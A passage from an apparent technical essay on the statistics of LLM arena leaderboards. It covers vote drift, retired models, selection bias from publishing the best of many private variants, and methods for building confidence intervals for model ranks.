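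Scores can change when voters choose "both are bad" more often, even if their preferences between models stay the same. Chen and colleagues count that vote as half a win for each model, like a tie. Suppose the share of votes with a winner falls from 71% to 56%, roughly the drop they found during 2024, and the stronger model keeps winning 66.5% of those votes. Its lead shrinks from about 83 points to 65. A model that received most of its votes in January would therefore look further ahead of its rivals than an equally good one that received most of its votes in August.

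Votes cast in the same week were also correlated. When Chen and colleagues grouped votes by pair of models, the standard error of the trend in "both are bad" votes was 0.07 points a month. It rose to 0.18 when they also grouped votes by week. Much of this shared variation should cancel in a comparison of two models that received votes in the same weeks, but it may not if one model's votes ended before the other's began.

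The prompts changed too. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the share of Russian prompts on Chatbot Arena rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. (Many of the authors work at Cohere, an AI company with models on the leaderboard.) If a model beats a rival 60% of the time on Russian prompts and 50% on all others, that increase alone adds 10 rating points to its lead.

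A change in how the site collects votes can have a similar effect. According to Arena, the votes it has added from ordinary chats since May 2026 involve longer and harder prompts and more coding. They also include no ties, because Arena drops the comparisons that people skip. Without ties, the same preference can produce a larger score gap than it would in Arena's other votes.

### Retired opponents and new pairings

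Leaderboard sites retire old models, so scores average over different periods. Shifts in voters and prompts therefore distort comparisons more than they would if every model kept collecting votes. Singh and colleagues counted 243 public models on Chatbot Arena, 47 of which the site officially listed as retired. They classified 205 as silently retired because these had averaged ten or fewer votes between March 3 and April 23, 2025.

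These counts overlap, since they add up to 252. If all 205 models were inactive, between 158 and 196 of them were missing from the official list, which is still most of the models on the site. LMArena promised in its reply, *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, to mark retired models explicitly, and according to its 2026 policy, a public list records all of them.

A list shows readers which scores may be out of date, but it doesn't make those scores comparable with newer ones. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, an earlier version of the rules, allowed the site to remove models from the leaderboard a month after they went offline, so that the rankings would reflect live comparisons.

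Singh and colleagues simulated how retiring a model can change a ranking. Four models, A to D, competed on two kinds of task. Most votes came from the first task in the first half of the simulation and from the second task in the second half. Retiring D halfway through left D and A lower in the ranking than they would have been if D had stayed, and B and C higher.

The simulation shows the mechanism, but its numbers are extreme. D beats B 10% of the time on the first task and 80% on the second, a swing of more than 600 Elo points. The win rates within the second task also don't fit the Bradley-Terry formula. A beats D 80% of the time and D beats B 80% of the time, so under the formula A should beat B 94% of the time. The simulation sets this rate at 60%, counting ties as half a win. The reversal therefore isn't an estimate of how much retirement distorts Arena's ranking.

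A second simulation gave seven models fixed strengths but restricted which pairs could be compared. These sparse pairings left the bottom four models in the wrong order after 2,000 votes. Unlike retiring models under changing conditions, sparse pairings create noise in the scores that more votes will fix, as long as votes still link all the models and nothing else changes.

Changing which models are paired can change the ratings even if the models, voters and prompts stay the same. Suppose models A and C both play B and D, and C does 50 rating points better than A against B but only as well as A against D. If A and C each face B and D equally often, the Bradley-Terry fit puts C about 25 points ahead of A. If the site retires D before C arrives, A and C are compared only through B, and C's lead is 50 points.

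Some models are also sampled far more often than others. Singh and colleagues found that single models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's sampled votes in early 2025, while no model from the startup Reka exceeded 3.3%. Inverse-probability weights correct for these differences, except between models that were never paired.

### One model entered twice

In March 2025 Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model, without telling LMArena they were the same. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied that the intervals overlapped and the difference was within the expected noise, and it gave slightly different figures for the pair.

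To see whether the gap is surprising, we can estimate its standard error. We divide the half-width of each interval by 1.96 to get that interval's standard error, then take the square root of the sum of the squared standard errors. When an interval is lopsided, the table uses the average of its two sides as the half-width.

| Figures from | Lower copy | Higher copy | Gap | Standard error of the gap | Chance of a gap at least this large |
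|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | 1052 ± 21.5 | 1069 ± 21 | 17 | 15.3 | 27% |
| LMArena | 1054 ± 20 | 1069 ± 27 | 15 | 17.1 | 38% |

Neither gap is surprising. With the first set of figures, two identical models would differ by 12 points on average. This assumes the errors in the two scores are independent, but their correlation would have to be nearly 0.7 for the 17-point gap to reach the usual 5% threshold. The result therefore fits LMArena's intervals, as LMArena said, but a company could still gain four places by publishing the copy that happened to score higher, as Singh and colleagues said.

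Entering the same model twice is an unusually direct test of the intervals, because the true gap between the copies is known to be zero. Unlike a simulation, it uses real voters and prompts. But one pair of copies provides very little evidence. A 17-point gap is only about 1.3 times as likely if the published standard errors are correct as it would be if the correct ones were twice as large.

The test also can't detect the main effect of repeated voters. Someone who likes Aya's style will favor both copies, and if the site shows the copies over the same period and at the same rate, chance decides which copy gets each of their votes. Their taste can raise both scores, but it doesn't systematically widen the gap. Even if every voter cast hundreds of votes, the standard error of the gap would be about right, although the standard errors of the two scores would be too small.

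Entering the second copy of a model several months after the first would test stability better, because the gap between the two copies' scores would then include the effect of any change in voters, prompts and opponents. An arena could do this regularly with a few models whose files are fixed. Many pairs of copies would give much stronger evidence than one.

### Publishing the best of many variants

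A company that tests several variants in private and publishes only the best one can gain both by finding a better model and by picking a score that came out too high by chance. Singh and colleagues identified 27 private variants from Meta on Chatbot Arena in the run-up to Llama 4, mostly by asking anonymous models who had made them.

The second gain exists even if all the variants are identical. Each score is the true score plus a chance error, and the highest score usually has a positive error. On average, the highest score is too high by 0.56 standard errors with two variants, 1.54 with ten and 2.25 with 50.

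For N identical variants with n votes each, Singh and colleagues give the approximation

upward bias = (347/√n) × √(2 ln N)

where 347/√n is the standard error in Elo points for evenly matched models. With 3,000 votes each and 50 variants, it gives 17.7 points. The approximation is somewhat high for so few variants, and the factor of 2.25 gives 14 points instead.

LMArena's simulation gave about 11 points for the same case. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, gives a scaling law that depends on the logarithm of the number of variants M and on the number of votes n. For normally distributed errors, the law is C√(log M/n), which is the formula above with C standing for the constants. Ties may explain why LMArena's figure is lower than 14 points, since they reduce the standard error. If a third of votes are ties, the bias drops to just under 12 points.

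So the two sides nearly agree about identical variants. But even this modest bias makes the interval around the winning score very unreliable. With 50 identical variants, a 95% interval around the highest score contains the true score only 28% of the time.

The larger disagreement is about variants that differ in quality. In one simulation by Singh and colleagues, the variants had an average true score of 1200, and testing 20 of them raised the best score by about 50 points. The summary of the same section gives an increase of about 100 points from ten variants. A 50-point increase requires the scores to have a standard deviation of about 27 points. *Feedback on Figure 7* objects that the simulation just draws scores from a bell curve, so the result depends entirely on the chosen spread. The current version of Singh and colleagues' paper describes simulated votes and a Bradley-Terry fit,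 but it still assumes the spread of the variants' scores.

LMArena also argues that real differences between variants shouldn't count as bias, because a benchmark is supposed to help companies find their best model. If the true scores follow a bell curve, we can split the gain from testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes each into its two parts:

| Standard deviation of true scores | Gain in published score | Part from a better model | Part from luck |
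|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| 10 points | 27 | 19 | 8 |
| 20 points | 47 | 43 | 4 |

The gain is measured relative to the average variant. When the variants differ more in quality, the total gain is larger but luck contributes less, because the best variant is more likely to get the highest score. This supports LMArena's objection to treating the whole gain as statistical bias.

The competition may not be fair. A company that can test 50 variants in the arena before choosing one has an advantage over a company that must choose without arena votes, even if its models are no better on average. "Better" here means better at winning votes on this site, so the chosen variant may not be the best for other uses.

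There is little direct evidence on how much private variants differ. Singh and colleagues entered two different variants of Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1097 and 1059. The standard error of this 38-point gap is about 17 points, so the gap is probably at least partly real. A spread of 20 points or more among variants is plausible, but one pair from one company isn't enough to establish it.

LMArena also argues that fresh votes quickly remove the selection bias. They do remove the part due to luck, because new voters don't know which variant was lucky the first time, but how quickly depends on what the site does with the test votes. Suppose luck has added 14 points after 3,000 test votes. If the site combines those with 2,000 fresh votes, about 8 points of luck remain, which is more than the gap between first and second place in November 2026. After 27,000 fresh votes, about 1 point remains.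 If the site ranks the model on fresh votes alone, the luck disappears immediately, though the interval is wider at first.

In its reply, LMArena said it planned to label a model's score "provisional" until the model had 2,000 fresh votes, if its developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel. Under the 2026 policy, Arena marks the score of any model it tested before release as preliminary until there are "enough" fresh votes. The policy doesn't define "enough" or commit Arena to dropping the test votes, which would be the simplest remedy.

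### Scores that vary over time

A leaderboard can let scores change over time. Fang and colleagues describe extensions of the Bradley-Terry model that replace the fixed score s_i with a function of time, s_i(t), so the chance that i beats j at time t depends on s_i(t) - s_j(t).

*Nonparametric Estimation in the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model* (2020) estimates these functions by kernel smoothing, which gives more weight to votes cast close to the date of interest:

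fitted s(t) = the scores that maximize the sum of K((t_k - t)/h) × (log-likelihood of vote k)

Here t_k is the date of vote k, K is a function that shrinks as the vote gets further from t, and the bandwidth h sets how quickly it shrinks. With a smaller h, the estimate follows changes more closely but uses fewer votes.

If a model gets 1,000 votes a month against well-measured opponents of similar strength, a score based on a full year of votes has a 95% interval of about ±6 points, while a score based on only the last month has one of about ±22 points. The one-month interval is wider by a factor of √12, or about 3.5.

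But if the model is improving by 5 points a month, the full-year score is about 30 points behind its current strength, far outside the 6-point interval. The best window for this model is about two months, which leaves the score about 5 points behind with a standard error of about 8. A site can't know the best window in advance, because it depends on how fast the model is changing.

Intervals for time-varying scores also need their own theory. *A Spectral Approach for the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model* (2023) notes that the large-sample distribution of the maximum likelihood version was still unknown. It combines kernel smoothing with Rank Centrality, which scores each model by how often a random walk from losers to winners visits it. The paper derives the distribution of the resulting scores, which gives a basis for calculating intervals.

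A fit that lets scores vary over time still needs something to connect different months before their scores can be compared, because the votes from any one month determine only the differences between scores. Models whose files don't change can provide that connection if they keep collecting votes. Chen and colleagues used such models in a similar way for "both are bad" votes. Adjusting each model's votes by the monthly changes seen in other fixed pairs reduced the average trend from 1.40 to 0.19 percentage points a month.

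If A and C in the opening example had both faced the same unchanged model, a fit that let B's score vary could have recovered the 50-point gap between A and C. A site should keep several unchanged models in circulation, because a shift in prompts might favor any one of them. If the site knows when a model changed, it can list the new version as a separate model, and only that version has to start again with few votes.

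## What it takes to say that one model ranks above another

A model's true rank is one plus the number of models with higher true scores, so it depends on every score on the leaderboard. The interval for one model's score therefore doesn't show which ranks that model could hold. A model whose score is far from the others can keep its rank despite a wide interval, while a drop of a few points can move a model down several places if many scores are close to its own. A model's rank can also change without any new votes on it, if a new model enters above it.

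### Raw rank and rank spread

Arena reports two figures for each model, under a rule that was in use by June 2026. The raw rank is the model's position when the site sorts all models by score. The rank spread is the range of positions that the score intervals allow:

best rank = 1 + (number of models whose lower bound is above this model's upper bound)

worst rank = 1 + (number of models whose upper bound is above this model's lower bound)

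Arena describes a model's best rank as its rank in an optimistic scenario, where its true score is at the top of its interval and all other models' true scores are at the bottom of theirs. The worst rank is its rank in the reverse scenario.

LMArena's sample output for Arena-Rank lists the top ten models in a file of about 140,000 votes. The last two columns show the results of applying the rule to these ten models, first with the published intervals and then with a design effect of 2, which makes every interval 1.41 times as wide.

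| Model | Score | 95% interval | Rank spread | Rank spread, design effect 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1124.1 | 1117.6 to 1130.5 | 1 | 1 to 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March preview | 1097.9 | 1082.0 to 1113.8 | 2 to 6 | 1 to 9 |
| Grok 4 | 1093.3 | 1078.4 to 1108.3 | 2 to 8 | 2 to 9 |
| o3 | 1079.4 | 1072.9 to 1085.9 | 2 to 9 | 2 to 9 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 1078.1 | 1071.3 to 1084.9 | 2 to 9 | 2 to 10 |
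| Gemini 2.5 Pro, May preview | 1074.8 | 1064.6 to 1085.1 | 2 to 10 | 2 to 10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1074.5 | 1067.2 to 1081.8 | 3 to 10 | 2 to 10 |
| Grok 3 preview | 1071.3 | 1063.7 to 1078.9 | 3 to 10 | 2 to 10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, experimental | 1067.2 | 1059.4 to 1075.0 | 4 to 10 | 2 to 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1061.3 | 1055.3 to 1067.2 | 6 to 10 | 5 to 10 |

Grok 4's interval runs from 1078.4 to 1108.3. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro has a lower bound above 1108.3, so Grok 4's best rank is 2. Seven other models have an upper bound above 1078.4, so its worst rank is 8. One of those seven, the Grok 3 preview, has an upper bound just 0.4 points above 1078.4. DeepSeek-R1's worst rank is 10 instead of 9 because its interval overlaps Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 0.03 points.

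The March preview has the widest score interval in the table, but its rank spread covers five places. DeepSeek-R1's interval is less than half as wide, but its rank spread covers eight places because more models have scores close to its own.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's position as the sole first-place model is less secure than it looks. Its interval would meet the March preview's if all standard errors were 17% larger, which requires a design effect of only 1.37. The design effect would be about that large if each voter cast 100 votes in an arena of 50 models and the intra-voter correlation were 0.1.

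Score intervals are a better guide than rank spreads to whether the order of two particular models is in doubt. Arena also says that two models are tied if their rank spreads overlap, but this rule is too broad. It would make Grok 4 (2 to 8) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (6 to 10) tied, even though Grok 4's whole score interval lies above Flash's. Grok 4 could be as low as eighth and Flash as high as sixth, but not both at once.

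The range of possible ranks for a model can be much wider on category leaderboards, which use only part of the votes. In *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that the top model on Arena's math leaderboard in October 2026 could rank anywhere from 1 to 29. The top five models averaged 27 possible ranks each.

### Separate intervals or a joint one

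The formula for the best rank comes from LMSYS's 2024 paper. Arena now applies it to a separate 95% interval for each model, but the paper used a joint confidence set, a region that contains all the true scores at once with 95% probability. With the joint set, there is a 95% probability that no model's best rank is worse than its true rank, so the leaderboard doesn't understate any model. Swapping the upper and lower bounds in the formula gives a ranking that, with the same probability, doesn't overstate any model.

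Separate intervals don't have this guarantee. Among 427 of them, about 21 should miss their true scores even if the votes meet every assumption. Most of these misses don't make a rank spread wrong, because that happens only when the rule places a model above one whose true score is equal or higher.

The more models are close together, the more likely the rule is to separate equally good ones by chance. Suppose several models are equally good, and their scores have independent errors and the same standard error. The rule separates two of them if their scores differ by more than 3.92 standard errors. The chance that this happens to at least one pair is below 5% for five models, but 15% for ten and 38% for 20. On a real leaderboard the models aren't all equally good, so the risk comes mainly from groups of models with similar scores.

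LMSYS wrote that the joint version is "technically required" for a ranking, but also that it is more conservative, and so reported both kinds of interval. The joint version is very conservative indeed. LMSYS built it from the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom fewer than the number of models, so each model's interval extends

√(95th percentile of chi-squared) × (standard error)

to either side. That is 4.1 standard errors for ten models, 8.1 for 50 and about 22 for 427, instead of 1.96. With ten models, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rank would run from 1 to 3.

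Most of this extra width is avoidable. The chi-squared region covers every combination of scores, such as the average of five models minus the average of five others, but a ranking uses only the scores themselves. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% error allowance equally among the models, also covers all the scores at once. Its intervals extend 3.3 standard errors on either side of each score for 50 models and 3.9 for 427.

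### Overlapping intervals don't prove a tie

For a single pair of models, Arena's rule is too strict. It separates them only if the gap between their scores exceeds the sum of the two half-widths. But it is unlikely that one score is far too high while the other is far too low, so the gap is more certain than that sum suggests. The standard error of the gap is

standard error of (s_i - s_j) = √(V_ii + V_jj - 2V_ij)

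where V_ii and V_jj are the variances of the two scores and V_ij is their covariance, which measures whether their errors tend to go in the same direction. A gap of more than 1.96 of these standard errors is significant at the usual 5% level.

Grok 4 leads the Grok 3 preview by 22 points, and their intervals overlap by 0.4 points. LMArena's output doesn't list covariances, but with this many models they should usually be small. If we treat the covariance as zero, the standard error of the gap is 8.5 points, so the lead is 2.6 standard errors. Two equally good models would produce a gap this large only about 1% of the time.

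When two scores are equally precise and their errors are independent, their 95% intervals stop overlapping once the scores differ by 2.77 standard errors of the difference. Requiring intervals not to overlap therefore wrongly separates equal models in only 0.6% of comparisons, not 5%. A rule this strict can miss real differences between two models, but it can still produce too many false separations across a long list because the errors add up over many comparisons.

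Testing every pair at 1.96 standard errors would make the second problem worse. If we test Grok 4 against each of the other nine models, it beats five and loses to one, which puts it between second and fifth. That range is much narrower than Arena's 2 to 8, but it depends on nine tests, each of which could give a false result.

### Five systems and 211 votes

The covariance matters more when there are few models. In their design for CoArena, Kovuru and Jannu work through an invented example with five systems and 211 votes, each from a different voter. System A has 1,140 points (interval 1,073 to 1,206) and system B has 1,050 (interval 988 to 1,111), so the intervals overlap by 38 points.

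CoArena computes rank bands by drawing a random score for each system from a bell curve centered on its fitted score, ranking the systems by these scores, and repeating this 2,000 times. System A's band is 1 to 2, and it ranks first in 97.3% of the draws.

These draws treat the five scores as independent. Kovuru and Jannu acknowledge this and argue that it "errs toward wider bands", which would make it a safe shortcut. In their own example it errs toward narrower ones. CoArena centers its scores so that they average to a fixed number. If A's score is too high, the other scores must be too low on average, so the covariances tend to be negative. In a balanced field of K systems whose scores all have variance v,

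covariance of two scores = -v/(K - 1)

variance of the gap = 2v × K/(K - 1)

Ignoring the covariance gives a variance of 2v, which is too small. The correct standard error is 12% larger with five systems but only 1% larger with 50.

Refitting the 211 votes gives a covariance of about -0.0065 between A and B, compared with variances of 0.038 and 0.033. Including the covariance raises the standard error of A's 90-point lead from 46 points to 50 and lowers the chance that A is ahead of B in a random draw from 97.3% to 96.2%. The change is small, but leaving out the covariance makes A's lead look more certain than it is.

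Kovuru and Jannu's claim would be right if CoArena fixed one system's score at zero instead. An error in that system's record would then shift all the other scores in the same direction, so their covariances would be positive. In a balanced field, ignoring those covariances would overstate the standard error of the difference between two of these scores by a factor of 1.41. A good reason to use a test that includes the covariance is that it gives the same result under either convention.

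The 95% interval for A's lead runs from -9 to 188 points, so 211 votes are not quite enough to show that A is better by the usual two-sided standard. If repeated voters produced a design effect of 1.4, the chance that A is ahead in a random draw would fall to 93%.

### Intervals made for ranks

The economists and statisticians Magne Mogstad, Joseph Romano, Azeem Shaikh and Daniel Wilhelm developed a general method that builds intervals for ranks from score differences. Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026), in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, adapted it to Arena votes. For model j, it works as follows:

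1. Compute an interval for the gap between j and each other model, wide enough that all these intervals are right at once with 95% probability.
2. Count the models that are clearly better than j and those that are clearly worse, meaning that the interval for the gap excludes zero.
3. The best rank is one plus the number of clearly better models. The worst rank is the total number of models minus the number of clearly worse ones.

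To set the interval width, the method simulates errors from a normal distribution with the estimated covariances. It records the largest error in any gap in each simulation, measured in standard errors, and uses the 95th percentile of these maximums in place of 1.96. For one model among ten of similar precision, this multiplier is about 2.7, much smaller than the chi-squared region requires, because the method covers only the differences that determine the rank.

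The resulting rank interval has marginal coverage, meaning it contains that one model's true rank with 95% probability. To cover all models' ranks simultaneously, the method includes the gap between every pair of models in step 1, which raises the threshold for ten models to about 3.2.

Whether a reader needs a marginal or a simultaneous interval depends on how they chose the model. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) explains that marginal coverage doesn't guarantee valid conclusions about models selected after the ranking, while simultaneous coverage holds under any selection. A company asking about its own model can use a marginal interval, but a reader who picks a model because it stands out on the leaderboard needs a simultaneous one.

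Avelar Menendez and colleagues let scores depend on the type of prompt and calculated marginal intervals for the ranks of ten models in each of ten categories. Only two of the 100 intervals narrowed to a single rank. One of them put Grok 4 first for prompts tagged "Specificity", a result they describe as statistically supported dominance. But with 100 marginal intervals, about five could miss the true rank, and this one stands out because it is so narrow. The wide intervals give better support to their broader conclusion that many apparent differences in rank aren't statistically distinguishable.

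The statistician Sture Holm devised a simpler correction for multiple tests. In *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) apply it to 45 models in the same 140,000-vote dataset. To find a model's worst rank, they test whether it beats each rival, starting with the strongest result. With nine rivals, that result must pass a test at one ninth of the error allowance, the next at one eighth, and so on until one fails. To find the model's best rank, they use the same procedure to test whether each rival beats it.

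Two of Grok 4's nine comparisons with the other models in the table pass, those against Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick. Its lead over the Grok 3 preview is 2.6 standard errors, now short of the required 2.7. Its rank interval is 2 to 8, the same as under Arena's rule.

This agreement is partly a coincidence that depends on the number of models. Two equally precise intervals separate when the scores differ by 2.77 standard errors of the difference, which is almost exactly the threshold for a Bonferroni correction with nine comparisons. With 44 rivals, the strongest result must reach 3.25, so Arena's spreads should be somewhat too narrow, as Neuhof and Benjamini's comparison shows. Their intervals match Arena's rank spread for 23 of the 45 models, are wider for 21 and are narrower for one. The largest change is for Claude Sonnet 4, whose range widens from 27–32 under Arena's rule to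 25–35 under Holm's.

Arena's shortcut therefore does reasonably well on a leaderboard of this size, usually missing by a place or two at each end. But the comparison of the two methods left out the hardest case at the top. Neuhof and Benjamini included only models with more than 2,000 recorded comparisons, and neither the March preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro nor Grok 4 appears in their list. Gemini 2.5 Pro's closest rival in that list was o3, 44 points behind, so both methods easily put Gemini 2.5 Pro alone in first place.

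Neuhof and Benjamini also tested bootstrap rank intervals, which cover the middle 95% of a model's ranks across the resamples. In simulated benchmarks without ties, these intervals covered the true ranks 98% of the time. When some models were truly equal, coverage fell to 66%, while intervals with Holm's correction stayed at 98%. Part of the drop comes from a strict definition of coverage, which requires the interval for a model in a five-way tie to include all five ranks. The result is still a reason for caution about CoArena's bands, which also come from ranking random draws. Those draws start from the fitted scores, so a lead that arose by chance in the scores carries over into the draws as if it were a real difference.

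### What these methods assume about the votes

Holm's correction works however the tests depend on each other, so the tests of Grok 4 against o3 and against DeepSeek-R1 may be correlated because both involve Grok 4. It doesn't protect against repeated voters, because each test still needs the right standard error. Neuhof and Benjamini took their standard errors from Arena-Rank, which treats every vote as independent, including votes from the same person.

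Avelar Menendez and colleagues made a similar assumption. They also split multi-turn conversations into separate comparisons and treated these as independent, although they may come from the same person discussing the same subject.

Gao, Shen and Zhang (2021), in *Uncertainty quantification in the Bradley-Terry-Luce model*, tackled a different difficulty, which is that most pairs on a large leaderboard may never meet. They proved that the error in a model's fitted score is approximately

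(sum over its opponents of observed minus predicted win rate)/(sum over its opponents of p(1 - p))

when each pair that meets does so equally often. Here p is the model's true chance of beating that opponent. The result holds even if each model meets only a small share of the others, as long as the number of opponents grows slightly faster than the logarithm of the number of models. From it, Gao and colleagues derive confidence intervals for individual ranks. But they assume that the Bradley-Terry formula is exactly right and that all comparisons are independent. If one person casts many votes on a model, the top of the fraction varies more than their theory allows.

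Sargent and colleagues drop the assumption that the formula is right and let the site choose pairs based on earlier votes. Their method computes simultaneous rank intervals using the full covariance and narrows them with an AI judge. The judge predicts votes on many extra prompts, and the method uses the human votes to correct the judge's bias. If the judge's predictions are uninformative, the method gives them almost no weight.

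The method still treats the prompts and the voters' preferences as independent draws from an unchanging population, so it doesn't account for repeated voters or changes over time. It also requires every pair of models to keep some minimum chance of being compared, which isn't the case in an arena that retires old models.

### Checking the leaderboard every day

A 95% rank interval has its stated coverage for a single look at the votes, planned in advance, but people check leaderboards constantly. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, simulated six equally accurate models on a benchmark and checked the rankings 200 times as results came in. In 30% to 51% of the runs, at least one rank interval with a nominal error rate of 5% was wrong. Repeated checking can cause the same problem with votes. Someone who waits until a favorite model pulls clear of its rival, then announces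 the result that day, is more likely to report a lead that arose by chance than someone who checks once at a planned time.

Methods that stay valid when results are checked after every vote often rely on imaginary bets. A gambler starts with one dollar and bets on A to beat B in each new vote. If A is no better than B, the bets are fair or unfavorable, and the chance that the gambler ever reaches 20 dollars is at most 5%. Reaching 20 dollars is therefore evidence that A is better, no matter when it happens.

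Khosravi and Huo use such bets for benchmarks on which every model answers the same questions, so their approach doesn't apply to arena votes. They describe a method by Gu and colleagues that gives rank intervals for pairwise votes and stays valid however often the results are checked. It divides the allowed error probability equally among all ordered pairs of models. With 427 models there are 181,902 pairs, so each comparison is allowed an error probability of about 1 in 3.6 million.

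The bets are fair only if earlier votes don't help predict the next one, so repeated voters can invalidate the betting argument. Suppose A and B are equally popular, but one voter prefers A and casts 20 votes in a row on the pair. After the first few votes, the gambler can guess how the rest will go and make money, even though A is no better than B.

### Rank intervals that allow for repeated voters

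CoArena's design comes closest to what an arena needs because its rank bands can use standard errors grouped by voter, but it leaves out the covariances between scores. An arena could easily include both, since the method of Mogstad and colleagues requires only fitted scores and a covariance matrix, which the cluster-robust formula provides. It could also bootstrap by voter and record the largest error in any score gap in each resample. Either way, it would need many voters, none of whom cast a dominant share of the votes.

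We can estimate how much clustering Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead over the March preview could withstand under each rule. The lead is 26 points, or 2.99 standard errors, again ignoring the covariance. A design effect of d divides the 2.99 by √d.

| Rule, applied to the ten models | Lead required, in standard errors of the gap | Largest design effect at which the leader is alone in first place |
|---|---|---|
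| One test against the runner-up | 1.96 | 2.3 |
| Holm's correction | 1.96 | 2.3 |
| Arena's rank spread | 2.55 | 1.37 |
| Marginal interval from simulated maximums | about 2.7 | about 1.2 |
| Simultaneous intervals for all ten | about 3.2 | not alone even without clustering |
| LMSYS's joint set from 2024 | 5.4 | not alone even without clustering |

Holm's correction is as lenient as a single test here because the leader easily beats the other eight models, so the comparison with the runner-up comes last and gets the full error allowance. All these thresholds except the single test's and Arena's depend on the number of models, and the dataset contains more than ten.

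Comparing every pair of models requires many more votes than comparing one pair. With a Bonferroni correction for all 90,951 pairs among 427 models, the threshold rises from 1.96 to 5.0 standard errors. Two evenly matched models would then need about 62,000 votes against each other, instead of about 9,500, for a confidence interval with a half-width of 7 points. A design effect of 1.4 raises this to about 87,000. Votes against shared opponents would reduce the number of direct votes needed. Someone who chose two models before looking at the scores would also need fewer votes, because they need only one test, with a standard error that allows for repeated voters.
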